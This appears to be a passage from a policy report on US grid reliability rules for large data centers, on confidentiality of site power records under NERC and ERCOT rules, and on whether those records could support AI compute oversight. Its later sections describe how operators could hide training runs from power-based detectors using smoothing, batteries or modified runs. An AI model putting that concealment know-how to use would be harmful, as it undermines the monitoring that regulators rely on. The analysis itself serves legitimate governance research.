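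ERCOT's main practical argument was that a later date would exempt much more load. In March, it counted 3,584 MW of large loads whose studies it had approved since November. In April, it estimated that moving the date to mid-April would exempt at least 10,000 MW more. The March figure left out projects that had not gone through the formal study process, which may explain some of the difference. Even the lower figure exceeds the 3,200 MW threshold, although the sites would not all be in one area.

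### NERC's planned standard

NERC left ride-through requirements out of its first standards for data centers and expects to add them in 2027, according to the American Public Power Association. A draft white paper by NERC's working group recommends applying a modified version of the Texas voltage limits to the whole country. Frequency limits would vary between the separate grids, according to Meier.

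The working group also drafted a request to begin work on a standard. The proposed scope covers voltage, frequency, tolerance of rapid frequency changes, recovery after a fault and the current that sites draw during a disturbance. The drafting team would have to decide how to treat cooling and where to measure compliance. It would also set requirements and start dates for existing sites and those with signed agreements, so NERC could eventually cover sites that Texas exempts.

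Another proposed standard would require computational loads to report unexpected disconnections, investigate their causes and develop fixes. This would extend duties like those in Texas to registered data centers elsewhere.

### PJM's proposal

On June 18, 2026, before the July load loss, FERC ordered PJM to address gaps in its rules for large loads and expressed concern that the rules had no ride-through requirements. PJM filed its proposal on November 16 and asked for it to take effect on January 16, 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026).

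The proposal covers computational loads of 50 MW or more. Existing sites would have one year to comply, or one year from the start of commercial operation if that is later. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of these loads and forecasts up to 30,000 MW of additions by 2030.

The technical details below come from PJM's September 2026 *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* and may differ from those in the November filing.

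| | Texas rule | PJM's September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 75 MW | 50 MW, connected at 100,000 volts or more |
| Existing sites | Mostly exempt | Must comply after a transition |
| Voltage below 0.35 | 0.15 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| Frequency range for ride-through | 57.5 to 63.0 hertz | 57.0 to 61.8 hertz |
| Recovery after a voltage dip | 90% within 2 seconds | 90% within 2 seconds |
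| Dip counters | Six dips in 90 seconds, if unavoidable | Six dips in 90 seconds, if unavoidable |

PJM's draft would also let PJM require an existing site to comply within 90 days if the site contributes to a serious reliability problem. Transmission owners could set stricter requirements than PJM's. The company that takes transmission service on a data center's behalf would have to ensure that the site complies, so PJM could enforce the rule through its existing customers.

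The most important difference between the PJM draft and the Texas requirements is their treatment of existing sites. PJM claims that its requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had followed them. That is plausible, because the draft addresses deep dips, high voltage and counting schemes, but PJM has not published the cause of disconnection at each site. A rule with the Texas exemptions would have done much less, because so much of the area's load was already operating.

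### What is binding where

| Area | Requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's grid | NOGRR282 | Binding on sites that are not exempt |
| PJM | Proposed ride-through rules | Awaiting FERC's approval |
| Dominion's and AEP's areas within PJM | The utilities' own requirements | Apply to the customers they cover |
| MISO | Draft requirements | Not yet in force |
| NERC's area as a whole | Planned disturbance-performance standard | Drafting still to come |

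The utilities' requirements are less detailed than the Texas rule. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) reports that Dominion requires large electronic loads to withstand at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. American Electric Power (AEP) requires large customers to ride through at least two consecutive voltage excursions. MISO's draft allows one second for recovery, compared with two seconds under the Texas rule.

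If FERC approves PJM's proposal as filed, a 200 MW data center that opened in Northern Virginia in 2024 will have to comply by January 2028. A data center of the same age and size near Dallas will remain exempt under the Texas rule unless it expands by at least 75 MW, although a later NERC standard could still cover it.

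## Who holds the data and who may see them

No single organization holds all the records about a large data center. The utility that connects the site usually has the most, and it passes some of them to ERCOT or another grid operator. NERC, FERC and the PUCT can obtain many of the same records, but they often have to ask for them.

### Where each record goes

The developer of a hypothetical 200 MW AI training site near Dallas gives the load survey and computer models to the utility, which uses them in its studies and shares them with ERCOT. Once the site is running, the utility sends ERCOT live readings from the substation. The billing meter's 15-minute totals go to the utility, ERCOT and the retailer that sells the site its power. NERC does not routinely receive any of these records.

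Event recordings stay on the recorder until somebody asks for them. After a ride-through failure, the customer's root-cause report goes to ERCOT. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) would hear about a serious event much sooner, because section 25.362 of its rules in the *Texas Administrative Code* requires ERCOT to telephone the commission's chairman and executive director immediately about any event that could harm reliability. A written report is due by the end of the next business day.

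Elsewhere, the local utility and a grid operator such as PJM or MISO hold most of the data. NERC and its regional entities, such as Texas RE, mainly see registrations, answers to alerts, audit evidence and disturbance reports. The new standards would largely keep this arrangement, though Meier says grid operators must also share operational data with other entities that need them. An auditor from Texas RE might sample these data to check that a company complied, but would not need a live feed.

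The table shows who would hold each record for a site in Texas. The rows on registration and audits depend on FERC approving NERC's proposals.

| Record | First holder | Others with routine access | Others with access on request | Retention | Public visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC registration | Texas RE and NERC | FERC | Not needed for the public entry | While the company is registered | Name, number, region and functions |
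| Connection request and load survey | Utility | ERCOT | PUCT, Texas RE, NERC, FERC | No fixed period | Totals only |
| Computer models and expected use | Utility or planner | ERCOT | PUCT, Texas RE, NERC, FERC | Updated at least every 13 months under CLO-001 | Estimated demand in some planning data |
| Telemetry | Utility | ERCOT | PUCT, Texas RE, NERC, FERC | As long as the grid operator archives it | Totals; more for some registered resources |
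| Billing data | Utility | ERCOT, retailer | PUCT | At least until bills are final | Totals only |
| Event recordings | Recorder's owner, usually the utility | None | ERCOT, Texas RE, NERC, FERC | 20 days on most recorders; three years once ERCOT requests them | None |
| Root-cause report | ERCOT | None | PUCT, Texas RE, NERC, FERC | No fixed period | Uncertain |
| Answers to NERC alerts | NERC | FERC, in anonymized form | FERC | No fixed period | Aggregated report |
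| Audit evidence | Registered company | Texas RE during an audit | NERC, FERC | Set by each standard | Penalty notices, some without names |

Planners may know more about AI use than any other holder of the data. In its May 2026 alert, NERC recommended that they collect information on each site's purpose, and it listed AI training and inference as separate examples. For a site with several uses, this information may include a percentage for each. NERC asked the alert's recipients whether they had taken this action, but did not ask them for the information itself.

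### NERC's confidentiality rules

Section 1500 of NERC's Rules of Procedure governs confidential information that NERC and its regional entities receive. It covers commercial and market information, critical infrastructure information, details of cybersecurity incidents, audit working papers and investigation files. The company that submits a document marks the parts it considers confidential.

An outsider who wants confidential material must show a need for it. NERC notifies the company that submitted the material and lets it respond before deciding. Anyone who receives the material must sign a confidentiality agreement. FERC can request material separately under section 1505. NERC must then notify the submitting company unless FERC directs otherwise, but the company cannot veto the disclosure. Other government authorities can use the same section if they have a similar legal right to reliability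 information.

Registration would therefore give a data center owner the right to direct notice from NERC about records the owner submits, along with its new duties. When a utility submits records about the site, the notice goes to the utility.

NERC may receive little information about individual sites even when it collects data regularly, as it does under MOD-031, its standard on demand data. Under the version described in FERC's *Demand and Energy Data Reliability Standard* (2015), companies give demand data to a planning coordinator or balancing authority, which passes them to the regional entity if asked. NERC explains in the standard that the recipients generally treat these data as confidential. Section 1500 applies once the data reach a regional entity, which typically combines them so that nobody can attribute a figure to one company.

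NERC publishes penalties but sometimes withholds the company's name. Electricity trade associations defended this practice in a *Motion to Intervene* (2019) at FERC, after a member of the public requested the missing details under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The notices on NERC's website gave the penalty and the standard violated, but omitted the companies' names and the steps they took to fix the problem.

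Section 1500 does not control what a utility does with its own copy of a site's data. Outside Texas, that depends on the utility's contract with the customer, state law and the grid operator's rules.

### What ERCOT treats as Protected Information

Section 1.3 of ERCOT's Protocols, in the version that ERCOT (2026) published for August 1, contains a long list of Protected Information. Some items stay confidential indefinitely, while others become available after a fixed period. These are the most relevant to data centers:

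| Protected Information | When protection ends |
|---|---|
| Metered load of a specific customer | No expiry date |
| Metered load of a specific retailer or scheduling entity | After 180 days |
| Information a market participant compiles that identifies a customer, including its past or expected electricity use | When the customer authorizes release |
| Status and metered data of a registered resource | Usually after 60 days |
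| Design and engineering data of a registered resource | No expiry date |
| Information the supplier marks as protected when handing it over | No general expiry date |

The third item best protects a statement that a site trains AI models. It covers "expected patterns of use" and the types of facilities that serve the customer. It does not cover information that nobody could trace to an individual customer, so ERCOT can publish the total demand of all data centers in its queue.

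A site that registers as a Load Resource gives up some of this secrecy. ERCOT publishes each resource's operating plans 60 days after the day they cover. Dispatch instructions to a specific resource lose protection after 180 days, and anyone can then request them. If a data center earns money by reducing its demand, the public may therefore learn when ERCOT told it to do so.

Companies that supply data cannot protect all of it by marking it confidential. Load flow cases, the data sets that planners use to calculate power flows, are on a separate list of unprotected items. They may include the estimated peak and off-peak demand of any load. ERCOT can still withhold parts of these cases as critical infrastructure information, such as detailed grid maps.

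Proposed power plants also get less protection than data centers, so the public can learn about them more easily from ERCOT's records. A plant's county, fuel, capacity and expected opening date stop being protected within two business days of its request for a full connection study. Section 1.3 has no equivalent provision for large loads.

#### Reports that come directly from the customer

Section 1.3 applies to information that a market participant gives to ERCOT, but the root-cause report under the ride-through rule comes from the customer. Many large customers are not registered in ERCOT's market. If such a customer does not count as a market participant, it is unclear whether it can mark its report as protected.

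Under the rules of the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), information that ERCOT collects under its own rules is confidential only if ERCOT's rules designate it as protected. A related PUCT rule, section 25.361, requires ERCOT to protect competitively sensitive information but refers back to section 25.362 for the details. ERCOT could resolve the uncertainty about whether these reports are confidential by adding them to its list of protected items.

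### Who can receive protected information from ERCOT

Section 1.3.6 lists the exceptions to confidentiality. Some apply to a particular agency, while others depend on the purpose of the disclosure. In this table, "supplier" means the company that gave ERCOT the data, often the utility.

| Recipient | Condition | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| PUCT and other Texas oversight bodies | A law, order or ERCOT rule requires disclosure | None required |
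| FERC, NERC or Texas RE | A request under section 215 of the Federal Power Act | ERCOT may post a list of data categories online |
| Utilities | Grid planning or operation, under a confidentiality agreement | To the supplier |
| ERCOT working groups | Analysis of a disturbance, under a confidentiality agreement | To the supplier |
| Research partners | Research for ERCOT, under a confidentiality agreement | ERCOT may post a list of data categories online |
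| ERCOT's vendors | Goods or services, under a confidentiality agreement | None required |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | An investigation or inquiry within its legal authority | None required |
| Government cybersecurity agencies | A cybersecurity incident | To the supplier |
| Other officials or the public | A law, regulation or order requires disclosure | To the supplier |

ERCOT can also disclose protected information with the supplier's written consent, or if it has already lawfully become public. Visitors to ERCOT's control room may see protected information on the screens, but they must sign a nondisclosure agreement and cannot take photographs.

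When ERCOT must notify the supplier individually, it generally also has to assert that the information is confidential and help the supplier protect it, for example by seeking a protective order or agreeing to release only combined figures. These steps do little for a data center whose utility supplied the data, because ERCOT notifies the utility. The Protocols require some suppliers to pass a notice on, but only to the creator of critical infrastructure information, and that creator must be ERCOT, its market monitor or a market participant. An ordinary customer would need a term in its contract with the utility to be sure of hearing about a disclosure.

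A customer that finds out can challenge ERCOT's decision at the PUCT if the decision materially affects the customer. The customer must notify ERCOT within five business days and file a complaint within 35 days. ERCOT then withholds the information until the PUCT rules. ERCOT's internal auditors must check its compliance with the confidentiality rules at least once every three years.

### Public-records law in Texas

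The version of Section 25.362 current to March 2025 requires ERCOT to let people request records about reliability, market operations and access to the grid. ERCOT normally has ten business days to provide any record its procedures make public. Requesters do not have to be market participants or explain why they want a record.

ERCOT explained how it thought these rules fit with public-records law in a *Request for Decision* (2021) to the Texas Attorney General. It argued that its Protocols define which records are protected, and the PUCT's rule supports this by relying on ERCOT's definitions. ERCOT also argued that a person whose request it refuses can seek review from the PUCT. This argument is weaker, because the provision ERCOT cited allows PUCT staff to seek a record's release but does not mention the requester. A requester would do better to rely on the appeal in ERCOT's own Protocols,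 but would have to show that the refusal materially affects them.

The PUCT has broader access than the public. ERCOT must promptly answer a request from a commissioner or the executive director for information they consider necessary to oversee ERCOT and the electricity markets, and it does not have to tell the data center when it does so.

Once the PUCT has a copy, its employees may disclose protected information only as the Texas Public Information Act allows. Under the Act, an agency that wants to withhold a record generally must ask the Attorney General for a decision. If the record may contain a company's trade secrets, the agency must try to notify the company, which can argue against release. A data center may therefore be more likely to hear about a public-records request to the PUCT than about one to ERCOT.

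Commission staff can also try to release protected information without a public-records request. The PUCT then holds a formal hearing, where anyone claiming confidentiality must give specific reasons and cite legal authority. ERCOT and the company that provided the information can take part.

### Three requests

#### A researcher asks ERCOT for one site's hourly load

If a university researcher asks for the hourly consumption of the 200 MW site throughout 2025, ERCOT should refuse. Item (h)(ii) of section 1.3.1.1 protects metered load data that identify a specific customer. This protection does not expire, and it applies even if the researcher has no commercial interest in the data.

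The researcher could get less specific load data, which ERCOT releases by retailer, area and 15-minute interval after 180 days and keeps available for six months. If a retailer had only one customer in an area, the retailer's total there would reveal that customer's load. ERCOT would then have a good argument for withholding the total, because Protected Information includes anything "containing or revealing" an item on the list.

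The load flow cases might also give the researcher an estimate of the site's peak demand. That would help with a study of data center size, but would not show when the site was busy.

If the researcher needs the actual hourly data, they have two better options. They can ask the data center, which has its own bills and can authorize their release. Or their university can become an ERCOT research partner, which would require it to do research for ERCOT and sign a confidentiality agreement. Under that agreement, the researcher could analyze the site's load but probably not publish it.

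#### FERC asks NERC for event records

If FERC asks NERC for records, such as recordings of data centers dropping load after a fault, section 1505 of NERC's rules requires NERC to provide the records it has, mark them as confidential and notify the companies that submitted them, unless FERC directs otherwise. FERC's authority comes from section 215 of the Federal Power Act.

NERC may not have the recordings, however, because the utilities would normally hold them. It could request them from the utilities directly or through Texas RE. The May 2026 alert only recommended that transmission owners supply such data, while CLO-003 would require whoever is responsible for a recorder to provide its data on request.

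NERC could also ask ERCOT for its copies. Item (l) of ERCOT's exceptions allows disclosure to NERC or FERC if the request falls under section 215. ERCOT does not have to notify each utility if its website lists that category of data. It must announce a new category to the market before adding it, normally at least ten business days before the disclosure, but it can give less notice if ten days is impracticable.

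FERC should get the records by one of these routes, although the data centers might not hear about it. FERC's own rules on confidential and critical infrastructure information, set out in its *Information and Requests*, then apply.

#### A federal agency with no energy mandate asks ERCOT for a list of AI training sites

The agency sends ERCOT a letter asking for the name, location and size of every site in Texas that trains AI models. No court order or law requires ERCOT to answer. ERCOT should refuse, because the list would reveal customers' expected use of electricity and none of the exceptions applies.

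The closest exceptions are too narrow. Item (l) covers only requests from FERC, NERC and the regional entity under section 215. Item (o) lets ERCOT share information with a government cybersecurity agency, but only about a cybersecurity incident. In a public emergency, ERCOT can also give critical infrastructure information to any government official without the usual notice. That provision might cover a substation's coordinates, but it does not cover other Protected Information, such as what a customer does with its power.

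Item (a) does permit disclosure if the agency has a subpoena or another legal order that binds ERCOT. ERCOT would first have to notify the companies that supplied the data, assert confidentiality and seek a protective order from the agency. The subpoena or other legal order would also have to respect constitutional limits on government access to business records.

The agency might instead ask FERC or the PUCT to obtain the list for it, but this would be hard to justify under the existing rules. A request to ERCOT under section 215 has to concern grid reliability, and the PUCT's access is for overseeing ERCOT and the electricity markets. Either body could have a legitimate reason to ask which sites train AI models, because training can make demand swing quickly, but it could not properly claim that reason just to help another agency.

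Even with a valid order, the agency might get an incomplete list. ERCOT's Load Resource records would identify only some of the sites, because registering as a Load Resource is voluntary. Its load surveys and models would help identify others. An order for existing records would not necessarily require ERCOT to work out which sites are used to train AI models.

### What is already public

NERC's compliance registry is public and will list the owners and operators of large computing sites if FERC approves the new categories. NERC also publishes its alerts and the aggregated responses to them, without naming individual utilities.

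NERC's incident reviews omit the data centers' names. ERCOT's public reports on its queue and its ride-through assessments give totals for the state or for groups of sites.

NERC used Aterio's commercial database of the locations and power demand of US data centers when choosing its registration threshold. A federal agency or researcher could start with the same database without requesting data from ERCOT.

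## Whether the data could serve AI oversight

NERC, FERC, ERCOT and the PUCT present their rules for data centers as ways to keep the grid reliable. No official body appears to have proposed using the resulting records for AI oversight, meaning government or treaty-based supervision of who trains large AI models and how much computing power they use. Researchers have suggested using power data for this, but mostly from ordinary utility meters or from sensors that nobody has installed yet. The records that NERC and ERCOT are starting to require could be a cheaper source, because companies will have to produce them anyway.

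The argument for reusing them has five premises:

1. Large training runs take place at sites the rules cover.
2. The records distinguish training from other uses of a data center.
3. The records identify who is training.
4. An overseer could lawfully obtain the records.
5. Using them for oversight would not make the grid less reliable.

If any of these is false, an overseer would need other evidence or new legal powers.

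### Proposals to use power data

An overseer has to find all the chips that could train a large model and check that their owners use them as declared, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). Researchers have proposed using power data for both tasks.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. Five of them, including Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), would use power monitoring to find undeclared facilities. An inspector would search utility records for a large load that hardly changes between day and night.

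Koopmanschap and Barten see clear limits to this method. A facility with 10,000 NVIDIA H100 AI chips draws about 10 MW. Crypto mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, so a steady load does not show that a building contains AI chips. The method also needs the utility's cooperation, and they treat it as a complement to satellite images.

Parshall is more optimistic and considers much smaller clusters. One proposed treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. Such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households. Its load is also unusually steady. Only six of 796 sampled buildings that each averaged at least 50 kilowatts had a load as steady as an AI cluster's.

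Power data would narrow the search, and inspectors would then visit some of the remaining buildings. Parshall estimates that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding, within two years, part of a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations that used clusters of this size. A run a tenth as large would require about 24,000 inspections a year. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. These estimates assume that an inspector always recognizes a hidden cluster.

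Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, compared readings from its power lines with those from customers' meters to locate cannabis farms that were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each farm used 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

NERC's and ERCOT's new records would add little to a search for a 26 kW cluster. NERC plans to register sites starting at 50 MW, about 2,000 times that size, and the useful data for such a search are on utilities' ordinary meters. The new records are better suited to checking large sites that are already known.

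*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six independent ways to check compliance with such agreements. One uses physical sensors, such as power meters inside data centers, to check that a company's declared computing adds up to the expected total. This would require new sensors, secure computers to analyze the data, and solutions to several technical problems. Utilities and data centers already have other reasons to install grid recorders, but those recorders measure whole sites.

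### Whether large training runs take place at covered sites

A site's power supply limits how much computing it can do:

Operations = site power / (overhead ratio × power per chip) × chip speed × utilization × time

The overhead ratio accounts for cooling and other equipment, and the power per chip includes the chip's share of its server's power. Utilization is the fraction of the chip's maximum speed that training achieves.

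Suppose a site draws 50 MW, NERC's proposed minimum, and has an overhead ratio of 1.2. Each of its H100s uses 1.4 kW, has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs at 40% utilization.

- The site can power 50,000,000 / (1.2 × 1,400), or about 29,800 chips.
- Together they perform 29,800 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.
- In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform about 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations.

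California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above the same threshold. A site at NERC's minimum could barely train a model with that many operations in 100 days if it did nothing else.

Newer chips perform more operations with the same power. Based on specifications that Parshall cites, a chip from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, uses about 1.5 kilowatts in an efficient four-chip server and performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the same 16-bit arithmetic.

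| Site power | Chip | Number of chips | Operations in 100 days | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | H100 | 29,800 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 97 |
| 50 MW | Blackwell | 27,800 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 46 |
| 1,000 MW | H100 | 595,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.9 |
| 1,000 MW | Blackwell | 556,000 | 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve these times, because the chips can perform about twice as many operations per second.

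The largest training sites are far above NERC's minimum. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centers and grids together, reports that AI training campuses now range from 300 to 10,000 MW and that 2,000 MW sites are already partly operating. A 300 MW campus with Blackwell chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight days. NERC expects its criteria to cover 86% of all data center load, and the share is probably higher for the largest training runs because their sites are so big.

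The power thresholds become less suited to AI oversight as chips improve, because a site can do more computation with the same power. NERC and Texas chose the thresholds based on what matters to the grid, and a 50 MW load has the same effect on voltage whichever chips it powers. With Blackwell chips, a 23 MW site could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, but it would be too small for NERC's registry and for the Texas Large Load class.

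Grid thresholds fit stricter AI rules even less well. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A half-megawatt site with H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 100 days.

The grid rules also set thresholds in megawatts per site, while the executive order set its threshold in operations per model. If one training run uses several sites, NERC applies its threshold to each separately. The rules don't cover sites that have no grid connection or are outside the United States and the parts of Canada that follow NERC's standards.

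### Whether the records distinguish training from other uses

Disclosures of expected use under CLO-001 may not mention AI training, and they describe an owner's plans. An overseer would need measurements to check what the site does.

#### The power signature of training

A training site's demand can swing from second to second even when its hourly demand is steady. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply for AI servers, reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when the chips pause to exchange results.

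*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) explains that power swings add up across a data center when most of its chips work on the same job. Inference may cause smaller swings because fewer servers work in sync, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier used the recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

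This result does not apply to grid instruments. The probe took 10 million readings a second and could not detect changes that repeat fewer than 34 times a second. At the scale of a whole site, the most useful signal is the cycle of computing and communication, which repeats about once a second, too slowly for the probe to detect.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that slower cycle in simulated readings from a data center's main power meter. In their model, power falls by about 30% during communication. Their detector works in three steps:

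1. It divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. It measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It looks for a peak that persists from piece to piece, allowing the frequency to drift, because overheating chips and congested networks slow real training runs.

The detector found at least 96% of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them, and it wrongly flagged 1% of recordings without a large run. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The detection rate fell to about a third at one reading a second, and the detector did no better than chance at one reading every two seconds.

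Most grid instruments would not meet these requirements:

| Instrument | Readings | Could it show the training cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | One every 15 minutes | No |
| Telemetry | Typically one every few seconds | No |
| Fault recorder | At least 960 a second in ERCOT, for about a second | No, the recordings are too short |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 a second, continuously | Yes, in principle |

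Not every large site in Texas has a phasor unit, but the dynamic disturbance recorders in CLO-003 could do the same job if they run continuously. An overseer would have to get the data quickly, because a recorder may keep it for only 20 days.

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the inspector owns the meter and can tell if someone has tampered with it, but under CLO-003 the recorder may belong to the data center.

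The 96% figure comes entirely from simulations, because measurements from whole facilities are generally proprietary. A utility with a phasor measurement unit at a known training site could test the method on real data.

The detector also picks up any regular cycle in power use, whatever the cause. Running a model on a large batch of stored questions can produce a similar cycle, as can some servers that process users' prompts. On one type of chip, the power controller caused fluctuations in the same frequency range. A positive result would justify questioning the operator but would not prove that training took place.

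#### Smoothing, batteries and mixed workloads

The fluctuations that reveal training are also the ones that grid operators want to reduce. Engineers are working on several methods:

- **Software.** The operators of the 100 MW-scale cluster tested a program that gives chips meaningless calculations during pauses, which keeps their power use up.
- **Power supplies.** With *EasyRider*, a server rack's own power use can fall by 80% while its draw from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes another power supply that filters out the swings.
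- **Batteries.** A battery can supply power during peaks and recharge during dips. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a finding that one type of battery system can offset only 40% to 60% of the fluctuations.
- **Scheduling.** *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their peaks and dips partly cancel out.

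Other work at the same site also complicates the signal. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) notes that fine-tuning and smaller jobs add fluctuations of different sizes and speeds. But these added fluctuations may be less of a problem for an overseer than equipment that smooths the load. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector still found the main training run when that run accounted for only 20% of the computing load. Detection fell to between 45% and 63% when equipment between the chips and the meter suppressed at least 90% of the signal near the run's frequency. A battery large enough to flatten the load completely would remove the signal.

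An inspector could still detect training behind such a battery by placing a meter between the battery and the chips. Neither NERC nor ERCOT requires a recorder there. If grid operators get data centers to smooth their demand, the grid records will therefore become less useful for AI oversight.

Operators could also alter a training run to hide it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of doing so, and only one often defeated the detector. Even then, the detector caught at least 87% of the runs within a day. In small experiments, runs concealed this way needed about two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

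A large job can last weeks or months, so ordinary telemetry would show the sustained rise in load even with smoothing. For example, it would show a site rising from 20 to 180 MW and staying there for 60 days. That pattern is consistent with a training run, but also with a new inference service.

#### Why energy use does not reveal the number of operations

A power meter cannot count operations accurately because the energy needed for one operation varies too much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured NVIDIA A100 chips and found that one operation used from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format and the data.

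They then tested how much undeclared work an operator could run without the total energy looking suspicious. The theoretical upper limit was 1.16 times the machine's capacity for its declared type of work, which can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. In a test, they hid work equal to 41% of capacity. The limit fell to about 6% only under strict conditions. Among other things, the inspector had to rerun the declared work on its own hardware and know the chips' clock speed, and grid records don't allow either.

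Power data are more useful for showing that a large run did not happen. If a 100 MW site averaged only 10 MW for 30 days, it could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, based on the Blackwell figures above. Even with 8-bit arithmetic and 60% utilization, the total would be about 3.9 × 10²⁵, well below SB 53's threshold. An overseer could reasonably rule out a complete run above that threshold at the site during that month.

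Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that many AI oversight proposals depend on identifying training reliably, including one that would restrict large training runs but allow inference. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop working as fine-tuning becomes more powerful and models gain more from extra computing during use. A detector could then identify training perfectly and still miss activity that a government wants to supervise.

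### Whether the records identify who is training

Neither the owner nor the operator that NERC plans to register has to be the company that trains the model.

Suppose a property company owns a 300 MW campus and leases it to a cloud provider, which installs its own chips and rents most of them to an AI company for 90 days. The property company would register as the owner, and either it or the cloud provider would register as the operator. The AI company would not appear on the registry, the electricity bill or the connection agreement. If another AI company then rented the same chips, none of these records would change.

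The recorder at the main connection cannot show which tenant is responsible for a training cycle, even if the cycle is clear in its data.

The premise is more likely to hold when an AI company builds and runs its own data center and registers it under its own name. Other sources can help. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, though owners may rent their chips out.

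An overseer could instead ask the landlord or cloud provider who its customers are. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require computing providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. NERC's registry would help an overseer decide whom to ask first, but the overseer would need separate legal authority to require an answer.

### Whether an overseer could lawfully obtain the records

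Most nonpublic records cannot serve AI oversight today. ERCOT's and NERC's confidentiality rules would keep an AI agency from getting them without a subpoena, another binding order or a new law.

Congress could give federal agencies access to the data, and Texas could do the same for state agencies. A workable law would have to name the records, limit what the agency may do with them, and state how long it may keep them and whether data centers receive notice.

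Parshall leaves most legal questions aside, but notes that US search law protects commercial electricity customers less than households. Some inspections may need only an administrative warrant. This eases the constitutional concern, but the confidentiality rules that bind NERC and ERCOT still apply.

A case in California shows why limits on use matter. Sacramento's public utility identified customers whose demand averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts and gave police lists of them to help find cannabis farms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued. A request about one registered 200 MW data center raises much weaker privacy concerns than a search through thousands of customers' meters, but Parshall's method for finding small clusters is closer to what Sacramento did.

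### Whether reuse would make the grid less reliable

#### Less candid disclosure

Planners depend on data center owners for information nobody else has, such as the settings of backup power systems. If writing "AI training" on a form could lead to an investigation, owners would have a reason to be vaguer. They might also involve more lawyers and share less after a disturbance, when engineers need to understand what went wrong.

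NERC could penalize owners who withhold required data, but penalties work less well when a rule leaves as much room for interpretation as CLO-001 does. A better reply to the objection is that overseers do not need most of this data. The objection is strong for root-cause reports and descriptions of expected use, but much weaker for registrations and metered demand, which owners cannot easily make vague.

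Reuse could also weaken the rules' legal basis, which is grid reliability. If NERC collected data partly to supervise AI, opponents could argue that it had exceeded its authority. The risk is smaller if NERC collects only what engineers need and Congress separately authorizes another agency to use the data.

#### Trade secrets

Detailed power data can reveal when a training run starts, how long it lasts and when it fails. Competitors could use this to estimate the size of a new model or guess when it will be ready. Baker and colleagues recommend confidential analysis, in which secure systems examine sensitive data and inspectors see only the findings. For example, an overseer could learn that a site's demand had stayed above a certain level but not see the readings.

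#### A map of AI sites

A list of AI sites with their grid connections and protection settings would be valuable to a saboteur or a foreign intelligence service. Keeping the locations secret would achieve little, since Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW unless someone has deliberately hidden them. Commercial databases also list many of them. The greater danger comes from combining a site's location with its electrical weaknesses and its importance to an AI company. An overseer does not need the computer models or protection settings, and could reduce this risk by never collecting them.

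#### Grid bodies' lack of AI expertise

Grid engineers can tell how much power a site used and whether it disconnected during a fault. They have no particular ability to judge whether a computing job was a training run or whether an AI law applied to it. They also have a lot of other work, including NERC's second phase of standards for data centers.

This is a good reason not to make NERC or ERCOT an AI regulator, but they could still supply measurements for others to interpret. The AI agency would then need some power engineers of its own, because it could easily mistake a battery's behavior or a batch of inference for something else.

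### Four possible holders

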